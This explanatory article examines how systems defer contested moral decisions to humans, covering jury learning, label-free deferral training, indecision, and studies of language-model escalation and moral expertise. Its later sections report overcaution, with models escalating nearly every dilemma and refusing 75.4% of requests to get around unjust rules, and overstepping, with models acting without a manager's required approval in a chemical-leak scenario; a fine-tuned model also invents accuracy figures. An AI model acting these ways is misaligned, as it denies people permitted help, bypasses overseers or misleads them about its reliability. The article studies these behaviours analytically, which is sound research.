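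Slower answers were no more stable. In the larger of two experiments, stability was 93.1% overall and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the most contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than when they repeated it (9 to 10 seconds). Boerstler and colleagues suggest that difficult choices cause both the delay and the instability. But a few extra seconds allow little reflection, and the participants didn't hear new arguments or discuss the patients with anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how a week of deliberation by an ethics committee would affect the answers.

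### A jury that someone chooses

Any single label favours some people's views over others', so Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning, which makes the choice of people explicit. A designer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views, and the software predicts how such a jury would vote.

They tested it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters had scored each comment's toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The raters had also given their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

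The software works like a film recommendation system, except that it predicts a rater's reaction to a comment that nobody has rated. It combines a language model's representation of the comment with what it has learned about each rater and about the groups the rater belongs to. To reach a verdict, it:

1. draws raters at random who fit the designer's description of each seat;
2. predicts each one's rating and takes the average;
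3. repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median of their averages.

The median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result, and the spread shows how often a different jury of the same composition would have ruled the other way.

The new method's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everyone. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, which suggests that much of the improvement came from treating people as individuals. The ordinary classifier was especially poor at predicting Black raters' scores, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the new method. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the new method's predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

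Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the original raters. On average, switching from the ordinary classifier to a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of raters disagreed on the affected comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Since the two systems also differ in accuracy, the choice of jurors may not explain every reversal.

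A small change to a jury could also reverse a label at the hospital. Suppose 80% of former patients would withhold in Case C, while 80% of people who have themselves received threats would disclose. A jury of seven former patients and five threatened people would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for withholding. Replacing two of the former patients with threatened people reduces this to 5.4, so the usual verdict becomes "disclose". The ethicist, who would disclose, would then usually be marked right instead of wrong. The software can search for the smallest change that reverses the verdict, which would at least show the hospital how much the label depends on who is on the jury.

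Someone still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They also acknowledge that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policies. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test different ones. They note that American courts let the parties argue about who sits on a jury, whereas their method lets a single designer decide. Their simulated jurors also don't deliberate, as they point out.

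If a deferral system's target label is the jury verdict that the software predicts, the software can produce that label for every new request. It is then right by definition and never has a reason to hand a case to a human. A jury gives the hospital a reason to consult people only if real jurors look at the cases and may decide differently from what the software predicts.

### Training without an outside label

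Many organisations have no labels except the verdicts of the people who will receive the deferred cases. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) try to train a system from those verdicts alone. As in their earlier test with crowdworkers, the system weights each person's answer. Here the weighted result also serves as the label, so training raises the weights of everyone who agreed with it and lowers everyone else's.

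If most of the people share a bias, this procedure preserves it. Suppose three quarters of a company's recruiters always judge men correctly but guess about women, and the remaining quarter do the opposite. A system that picks one recruiter at random is right on 87.5% of men and 62.5% of women. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training doesn't reduce this expected gap of 25 points. The system treats the chosen recruiter's answer as the correct label, so that recruiter always matches the label and gains weight, even when the answer is wrong.

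The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about who is likely to be good at what. For example, a moderator who writes in a certain dialect could start with more weight on posts in that dialect. In a simulation with two experts who had opposite strengths, a mild hint of this kind led to 92% accuracy, compared with about 60% when both started with equal weight. In a second test, 40 simulated moderators judged tweets, and the system started with information about only two good moderators for each of two dialects. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for a randomly chosen committee. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was about six points.

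The method can also find accurate people missing from the hint, but the proof assumes that accurate experts hold more than half of the starting weight for that kind of case. These people must also start with enough weight to be consulted sometimes.

For moral conflicts, this assumption brings back the original problem. Keswani and colleagues assume that a true label exists even though the system has no access to it, and they use such labels to score their tests. To check the assumption for Case C, the hospital would already need to know whether the ethicist or the privacy officer is right. Suppose the ethicist would disclose, the officer would withhold, and the ethicist starts with 70% of the weight. The system's verdict is then "disclose", and the officer loses weight for disagreeing with it. If the officer starts with 70%, the same training favours the officer. Either way the system becomes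 more confident, but its confidence comes from the starting weights.

### Error, disagreement and indecision

When each case has a single label, the deferral rule counts any answer that differs from it as an error, whatever the reason for the difference. The person may have made a real mistake, such as misreading the request, and would take the answer back. But two people may still disagree after both have checked the facts, or one person may be undecided and answer differently next week.

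Boerstler and colleagues' data help separate them. In their larger experiment, 52 people answered at least half of the questions, and up to 20 of those answers concerned the same pair of patients. After each choice, people saw which patient was about to receive the kidney and could go back. They went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, so obvious slips were probably rare.

The table shows the three pairs that divided people most. The last two columns are rough estimates from the published averages.

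| How the answers split | Average stability | Chance that two people differ | Chance that one person, asked twice, differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 46% | 20% |
| 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 50% | 19% |
| 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 40% | 17% |

When shown the same pair of patients again, people changed their own answer about two fifths as often as two different people disagreed. So a good part of the apparent disagreement would appear even if the hospital asked the same person twice, but more than half of it reflects lasting differences between people. Individual stability ranged from 50% to 100% on these pairs, and only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer when a pair was repeated. People were least stable when their other answers implied that they would give the two patients nearly equal priority.

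When the hospital uses its second label, the ethicist's own verdict, her indecision can make a model more accurate than she is. Suppose the label is the verdict she gave last month, and she is as stable as the average participant on the evenly split pair. If she judges the same request again, she matches her earlier verdict about 81% of the time. A model that always gives her usual answer matches it about 86% of the time, so under the deferral rule the model would decide the case instead of handing it to her.

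A survey that makes people choose may also hide their indecision, even if their answers never change. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

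Undecided people don't seem to pick at random when they have to choose. In the group that couldn't flip a coin, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. In the group that could, the figure is 77% if the coin answers are divided equally between the two patients and 89% if they are left out. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have liked to flip a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they couldn't.

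In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for indecision among 106 people who used the coin at least once. A model in which people flip a coin when the patients seem about equally deserving fitted 29 of them best. A model in which they flip when both patients seem highly deserving fitted another 22 best. A neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, fitted 30 best, and the rest were divided among other models. These counts are rough because the models were fitted to only 20 answers per person, but they don't support a single reason for everyone.

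The three causes call for different responses. If the cause is error, the hospital should hand the request to someone more careful, as ordinary deferral does. If people persistently disagree, a different person may give a different answer, so choosing the recipient amounts to taking a side. If one person is undecided, she could take more time, consult a colleague or report that either answer is acceptable. The hospital might then adopt a fixed policy, so that two patients in the same position don't get different treatment because she answered on different days.

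To find out why answers differ, a hospital has to keep each person's answers instead of one combined label, repeat some requests, and allow "undecided" as an answer. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* describes an earlier method by Gordon and colleagues that treats each person's stable opinion as the right answer for that person. This removes much of the noise from people changing their answers but leaves the disagreement between people. Gordon and colleagues report that even after such a correction, over a third of raters typically disagree with a decision that a comment is toxic.

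### Many moral cases are easy

Accuracy still means something in moral decisions, because many of them are easy. Boerstler and colleagues also repeated three pairs in which one patient had a much stronger claim. Over 99% of answers favoured that patient, and individual people's answers were at least 99% stable. Case A is probably similar, since a majority of the public, a panel of ethicists and almost any jury would refuse to give an employer an employee's diagnosis. When all the reasonable labels agree, the hospital doesn't have to choose between them, and a system that discloses the diagnosis has made a mistake.

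Some conflicts involving moral rules are also easy. For example, an emergency doctor treating an unconscious patient might ask the hospital about a diagnosis that affects the choice of drug. The written rule forbids disclosure without consent, but nearly everyone would disclose the diagnosis. A hospital can use cases like this to test whether its classifier and staff recognise obvious exceptions, and it can use the ordinary deferral rule to assign them to the classifier or a person.

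However, agreement can be misleading when people are forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when similar people could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A label from the forced version would record a near-unanimous moral judgment that most people would rather not make. Before treating a case as easy, the hospital should check that people still agree when they can decline to choose.

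Easy cases also give the hospital little help in deciding whom to ask about hard ones. Suppose 95 of 100 requests are easy and the other 5 resemble Case C. Switching the label from the majority's verdict to the ethicist's changes the accuracy of any fixed set of answers by at most 5 percentage points. But it raises the ethicist's accuracy on the 5 contested requests from 0% to 100%, and so changes who handles all of them. The overall score can therefore be high whichever way those 5 requests are assigned.

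The hospital could instead train the rejector to predict how much people would disagree about a request. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the label is the observed split among several people who judged each old request. The system could keep requests with almost no predicted disagreement and hand over the rest, even when its classifier can confidently predict the majority's verdict. This would identify contested requests, but the split gives no reason to prefer the ethicist to the privacy officer.

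## Whether language models hand over moral dilemmas

Instead of training a rejector, a hospital could ask a general language model whether to handle a request itself or pass it to a human. This would work only if the model can tell which requests are contested. *When to Make Exceptions*, an early study from 2022, tested whether language models could predict when people think it is acceptable to break a moral rule. A prompt based on research into moral reasoning improved the predictions, but the models had no option to hand a case to a human.

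### Acting or escalating

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave models that option. They tested eight models from four families on large sets of real records. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowdworkers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

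In each test, the model first made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human. In most tests the prompt also contained a "signal", such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the signal to measure how escalation changed.

Under Chow's rule, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below $1-c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the penalty for escalating and $c_w$ is the penalty for a wrong action. If the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for escalating, the threshold is 75%. The penalty for escalating is the same whoever receives the case, so the study concerns rejection rather than deferral to a particular human.

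When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models' implicit thresholds for escalating were very different. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each threshold by fitting a straight line to the model's escalation rates and finding the signal accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the signal is always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

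For the hospital with a rejection cost of 0.2, a model with a threshold of 56% would answer Cases A and B and hand over only Case C, at an expected cost of 0.53. With a threshold of 92%, the model would also hand over Case B, which would reduce the expected cost to 0.43, the lowest possible. Handing over all three cases would cost 0.60.

The models were also poor judges of their own accuracy. The researchers estimated each model's confidence by finding the stated accuracy at which it escalated as often as it did when given no accuracy figure. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments.

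### Stating the cost and training on it

An engineer could try to correct a model's threshold by stating the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, then counted how often each model chose correctly. The correct choice was to escalate when the accuracy in the signal was below 75% and to act when it was above.

| Model | No change | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
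|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, and most with both.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to get the error rate from the signal's accuracy, multiply it by the relative cost of an error, and compare the result with 1. For example, 70% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4 give 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the model should escalate. After this training, the model made the right choice 100% of the time with the original wording, even on the film task, which it hadn't trained on.

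When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm when errors are very serious, since almost any error rate then justifies escalating. At a cost ratio of 4, though, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught it to compare two numbers, which Moon's untrained models had failed to do, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. To use such a model on Case C, the hospital would have to supply a reliable probability, which it can't calculate without first choosing a target label.

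### Dilemmas about self-driving cars

The moral dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. In one example, the car must either stay on course and kill two elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill three passengers. Each model predicted one respondent's choice and then either acted on its prediction or escalated. Content filters blocked testing of the two GPT-5 models. The table shows results for the other six and their implicit thresholds from the main tasks.

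| Model | Implicit threshold | Accuracy on dilemmas, with signal | Escalated, with signal | Escalated, without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 61.2% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 70.4% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 70.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 65.8% | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 67.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 65.1% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

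The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas. Removing the signal changed the escalation rate by no more than 3 percentage points for five of the six models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognise that ethical dilemmas are inherently uncertain.

A simpler explanation is that the models were likely to be wrong, since they predicted only 61% to 70% of the choices correctly. That accuracy is below the implicit threshold of every model except Qwen3.5-9B, so the other models' behaviour on hotel bookings and loans already suggests that they would escalate most of these cases. Low accuracy is partly related to moral disagreement, because a model can't reliably predict one person's choice when people are divided. But people also disagree about films, and a model that escalates because it can't predict someone's taste in films hasn't recognised a moral conflict.

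Some models also escalate readily on any subject. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would escalate most hotel bookings even with a perfect signal, so their high escalation rates on moral dilemmas are weak evidence that they respond to moral content.

Neither explanation fits every result. Qwen3.5-9B was right more often than its threshold required, so it should have escalated fewer than half of the dilemmas, but it escalated 68%. Mistral Small had a lower threshold than Llama 4 Maverick and predicted more choices correctly, but it escalated more. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds come from straight lines fitted to noisy data, and some models respond more sharply to accuracy than others.

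Even if the models treat these dilemmas differently, they may be reacting to the mention of deaths rather than to a conflict between moral considerations. Researchers could test this by comparing dilemmas that divide people with ones on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to save five people or none. A model that recognises moral uncertainty should escalate the divisive dilemmas more often. Researchers could also include life-and-death questions that have factual answers, such as which of two drugs is safe for a patient, and match all the cases for predictive accuracy. The published results can't settle the question because they give only one overall rate per model, with and without the signal.

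The lack of response to the signal is also ambiguous. Without the signal, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 39.5%, but it escalated slightly less. It may have treated moral questions as ones no statistic could settle, or it may have failed to detect how bad its predictions were. Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 already escalated about 98% of dilemmas with the signal, so they could hardly have escalated more without it.

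### Why escalating nearly everything isn't routing

A rejector is useful only if it separates the cases that need a human from those that don't. Suppose again that 95 of the hospital's 100 requests are easy and 5 are contested, like Case C. One model escalates 98% of requests regardless of type. The staff receive nearly all the contested requests but also 93 easy ones, so they save almost no time. A second model escalates 80% of the contested requests and 5% of the easy ones. The staff then receive about nine requests, four of them contested, and the model wrongly keeps one contested request.

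If the hospital looked only at how many contested requests each model escalated, it would prefer the first model. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) avoids this problem when testing whether software agents know when to ask for help. Its main measure, Ask-F1, combines the share of necessary questions that an agent asks with the share of the agent's questions that are necessary. Applied to escalations, this formula gives the first model about 0.10 and the second about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

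HiL-Bench also reports the opposite fault. When it withholds information that agents need for ordinary tasks, current agents rarely ask for help at the right time, even when they have a tool for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked the models directly whether to escalate, which may be why the models often escalated. A hospital's assistant might not consider escalating unless it is designed to.

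A high escalation rate also doesn't show whether the model could choose between the privacy officer and the ethicist, because the study let it escalate only to a single unnamed human.

### Kidneys and coin flips

Dickerson and colleagues found almost the opposite behaviour in the kidney dilemmas. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to choose one of the two patients or flip a coin. People had often flipped the coin, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but much less often than people.

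The researchers then replaced "Flip a coin" with other ways of not deciding: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or the model needs more information. The change affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose not to decide.

The rate may also have been low because each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and the model continued a pattern of choosing a patient. When the researchers removed this history, three models flipped coins slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so on one such pair.

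Asking the models the same question many times didn't reveal much doubt either. When they had to pick a patient, they went against their own majority answer at most about 6% of the time, compared with 17% for people. The models agreed with people when one patient had a much stronger claim, but on the pairs that divided people, most models often favoured the patient whom most people rejected. Consistent answers from a model are therefore a poor sign that a case is easy.

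### Teaching a model to be undecided

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller open models on people's decisions. They used the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people for training and the last 10 for testing. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterward they often did, and they predicted between 56% and 66% of people's answers correctly, up from between 41% and 46%.

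But the trained models often flipped a coin in different cases than people did. In more than 60% of the cases where a model flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person flipped a coin. If people flipped coins in 30% of cases, as in McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment, and a model flipped at random, 30% of its flips would match the person's. Less than 40% of the trained models' flips matched, so the models may have learned how often to flip a coin much better than when to flip one.

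The prediction was difficult partly because the model had no information about whose answer it was predicting. When two people see the same patients, only one of them may flip a coin, so no model could predict both answers from the patients' descriptions alone. A small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's decisions predicted 76% of that person's other 20. The same kind of network, fitted to everyone's decisions together, reached 67% on a slightly different test. A hospital would therefore probably need a separate record of each person's uncertainty.

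Putting that record in a prompt may not be enough. When Dickerson and colleagues showed eight larger models the same 20 past decisions, the models correctly predicted only 43% to 54% of the person's remaining answers. Two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, predicted less accurately with the examples than without them.

### How both studies can be right

A model that refuses to flip a coin to allocate the kidney might still escalate the decision. Escalating leaves the choice to someone else, whereas a coin flip settles it without further judgment. Similarly, a doctor torn between two patients might refuse to toss a coin but still want to ask a colleague.

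The prompts and tasks also differed. In the driving study, every model had to predict another person's choice and then answer a separate question about escalation. In the kidney study, the models said who should get the kidney, in a single question that included all three options and offered no human who could take over. A model that always picks a patient in the kidney study could therefore also commit to a prediction every time in the driving study and still escalate afterward.

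The choice of models can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both tested Llama 3.3 70B. It escalated 97.7% of the driving dilemmas with the signal, but in the kidney study it never flipped a coin when the researchers set the randomness of its answers very low or very high. A cleaner test would offer the same models both coin flips and escalation on both kinds of dilemma.

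*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) shows that the answer options offered also affect newer models' responses. The researchers asked models about people's rankings, such as whether someone prefers one item to another, and sometimes left out the information needed to answer. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often answered anyway. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped overall, but on some questions about incomplete rankings it led Claude to choose that option even when the answer followed from the information given. Unlike moral dilemmas, these questions have answers that can be checked, so researchers can distinguish appropriate uncertainty from a habit of choosing the uncertain option.

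### Newer tests of rules and harm

The driving and kidney dilemmas lack the kind of moral-rule conflict found in the hospital example. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests something closer. In one of its three scenarios, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. The model's instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak. The model can enter the code or wait for human input.

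Each scenario had five versions that differed only in wording, and the stakes ranged from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered each combination 100 times. Wording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models it made a difference of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. A hospital that measured escalation with a single wording could therefore get a very misleading rate. The same problem could affect the results for the driving dilemmas.

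In the chemical leak case, models broke the rule more often when the harm was greater, except for those that already broke it nearly every time. Several smaller models consistently did as the engineer asked, which meant acting without the manager's approval. Libert and colleagues describe this as deferring to the engineer, but when two people want different things, a high rate of deference doesn't show that the model let the right person decide.

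*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates contacting a human from simply obeying a rule. Each scenario has a written requirement for approval, and following it allows an imminent loss to fall on someone who isn't present. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or log the request and contact the person who gives approval. The table shows how deliberating before answering changed each option's probability, in percentage points, compared with filler text. (The last column assumes that the three probabilities add up to 1.)

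| Model | Follow the rule | Contact the approver | Break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +12.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | −2.2 | +7.1 | −4.9 |

Deliberation made Llama-3.1 more likely to ask for help and OLMo-3 less likely. But asking for help wasn't a safe compromise, because the approver couldn't respond in time to prevent the loss. The only human reviewer, who also wrote the paper, would have broken the rule in nine of the ten scenarios they checked. If the threat in Case C is for tonight and the ethicist can't look at the case until tomorrow, handing it over would also be too late and would have the same effect as withholding the information.

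A model can also recognise a reason to break a rule and still apply the rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, although they discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. Such a refusal doesn't bring the case to a human who could make an exception. If the hospital's assistant refused in this way in Case C, the request might end with its answer of "withhold".

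Models sometimes suggest turning to a human institution even when that isn't one of the options they were given. *D2VBench* (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with a fixed list of actions. In 62 of 100 sampled answers that matched none of the actions, the models suggested taking the matter to formal channels such as the police or the courts. The researchers interpret this as avoiding risk and passing on responsibility. Because the sample included only answers that didn't fit the list, it doesn't show how often models do this in general.

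### Finding contested cases from a model's own answers

A hospital could ask a model the same question several times and hand the request to a person if the answers vary, rather than relying on the model to escalate it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. When a model's verdicts on the original conflict varied, altering the conflict was more likely to change its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

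Asking one model repeatedly would miss many contested cases, however. One model gave the same verdict every time on 96.1% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%, but pairs of different models agreed on only 70.8% on average. Comparing several models would therefore flag more cases. It is less certain that this would flag the cases that divide people, since models can agree with one another and disagree with most people, as in the kidney results.

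### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained a deferral system on moral conflicts and tested whether it sends them to the right person. The fine-tuned kidney models could choose a coin flip but could not hand a case to a person. The fine-tuned escalation model could, but its training contained no moral dilemmas and treated every human as equally suitable.

Existing data may allow a small test. In McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment, 62 people answered the same 15 kidney questions, with the option to choose a coin flip. Researchers could treat some of those people as possible recipients of deferred cases and use the others' answers as the target label. Fifteen questions are too few to train a rejector that would work on new cases, so the same people would need to answer many more.

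## Moral expertise and the authority to decide

A system that found every contested request would still need a reason to send it to the ethicist and not to the privacy officer. The deferral rule's reason is that the ethicist is more likely to be right. Applied to moral conflicts, this argument has four premises:

1. There is a standard by which an answer to a moral conflict can be correct.
2. On some recognisable kinds of conflict, some people meet that standard more often than others.
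3. The hospital can measure how often each person meets it.
4. Whoever is most likely to be right should decide.

If all four hold, the hospital should send each conflict to the person with the highest predicted accuracy. The hospital can set a standard for accuracy by choosing a target label, but that doesn't prove the label is right. Even if there is a right answer, the argument can fail in three ways: nobody may be better at finding it than anyone else, the hospital may be unable to tell who is better, or being better may not entitle a person to decide.

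### Whether some people judge better

Peter Singer defended moral expertise in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He was answering philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who thought that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that good intentions aren't enough to work out what to do. A person also has to gather the facts, decide which ones matter, combine them with her moral views and guard against her own biases. He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can think about these questions full time, so it would be surprising if they weren't better than other people at reaching sound moral conclusions.

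This is a reason to expect an advantage, but it doesn't measure one. Psychologists can't easily score moral answers as right or wrong, but they can test whether the answers change with irrelevant details, such as which other case the person read first.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of moral scenarios affected the judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios involved the familiar distinctions between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, acting and failing to act, and good and bad luck in an action's outcome. Order effects were about the same size in all the groups. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, so those principles may not correct their unstable reactions to cases.

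A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), used the trolley problem and a disease problem. In the trolley problem, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it kills one or, in another version, by pushing someone in front of it. The disease problem describes the same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. In Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 study, 72% of people preferred saving 200 out of 600 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the same certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

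In the 2015 study, 94% of the philosophers had PhDs. The order and wording of the cases affected them about as much as they affected academics from other fields. Making people wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested.

Before these experiments, philosophers could answer evidence of bias in ordinary people by claiming that training removes the bias. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. Tobia and co-authors point out that it requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be better. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), an earlier test, found that personality influenced the judgments of people with verified expertise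 on free will.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to ethicists. In a later study of five well-known biases, Horvath and Wiegmann found that some affected ethicists too, but that ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. These experiments use brief, invented scenarios, whereas an ethicist at work can call the person who sent a request, read similar cases and consult a colleague, the kinds of advantage Singer had in mind.

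Equal order effects also don't imply equal accuracy. Suppose disclosing is right in Case C, and that 70% of ethicists and 50% of other staff would disclose if they read an employer's request first. Suppose these figures rise to 90% and 70% if they read an emergency doctor's request first. Order shifts both groups by 20 percentage points, but on average across the two orders, 80% of the ethicists are right, compared with 60% of the other staff. The experiments therefore remove one reason to think the ethicist has an advantage, but they don't rule out that she has one.

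Her advantage might also come mainly from knowing which threats tend to be serious, what the law permits, and what happened after earlier warnings, rather than from moral insight. Routing requires only that she does better on a kind of request the system can recognise, whatever the reason.

Order effects also matter because the deferral system influences which requests she sees and in what order. The hospital could randomize the order and check whether her verdicts change. If they do, her accuracy depends partly on the order of the requests.

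### Finding out who is better

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that even if moral experts exist, the non-experts who need their advice can't identify them. He called this the credentials problem. To check whether advice on a difficult case was correct, a non-expert would need the knowledge she lacks. Other kinds of expertise are easier to check. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car to start, and a hospital can compare a radiologist's reading with a biopsy.

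The credentials problem arises in a deferral system because the rule depends on $q_j(x)$, person $j$'s chance of being right, and the hospital can't work this out from her answers without target labels. If it uses another person's verdicts as the labels, it measures only how often the two agree.

Agreement can be very misleading. Suppose there are two possible answers, the ethicist is right with probability $q$, the label is right with probability $\lambda$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

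$$a=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)(1-q).$$

If both are right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of requests. They would agree just as often if both were right only 20% of the time, so the hospital's records would look the same in either case.

With three people, agreement can reveal more. Suppose everyone's errors are independent and each person is equally accurate whichever answer is right. Let $b_j=2q_j-1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula for agreement then becomes $2a_{jk}-1=b_jb_k$ for each pair, and combining the three pairs gives

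$$b_1^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose the ethicist agrees with the privacy officer on 56% of requests and with a hospital lawyer on 62%, while the officer and the lawyer agree on 54%. For the ethicist, $b^2=0.12\times0.24/0.08=0.36$, so $b$ is 0.6 and her accuracy is 80%. But $b=-0.6$, an accuracy of 20%, fits the agreement rates equally well, so the hospital has to assume that she does better than guessing. It can then estimate her accuracy without any target labels.

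The method fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose the lawyer always repeats the officer's answer. The two then agree on every request, and the ethicist agrees with each of them on 56%. The formula gives the officer an accuracy of 100% and the ethicist 56%, although the actual accuracy of both is unchanged. People who share a religion, a professional code or a teacher will often agree on moral questions whether or not they are right, so the assumption that their errors are independent is hard to justify.

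One reply to Cholbi is that people can often recognise good reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. The officer might not think of leaving the patient's diagnosis out of a warning, but see at once why that matters when the ethicist mentions it. This gives her some evidence about the ethicist's judgment. But a hospital that scored its staff by how often they convinced their colleagues would reward persuasiveness as well as good judgment. It would be safer to check the factual parts of a verdict, such as whether the ethicist was right about which threats were genuine.

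An experiment by Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, suggests that it would be a mistake for a hospital without a record of accuracy to rely on trust instead. They asked 428 people online to act as drone operators in a simulation. Some had to choose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, for example between a location with an 83% chance of saving 34 people and another with a 51% chance of saving 87. Others had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, given similar odds of killing bystanders.

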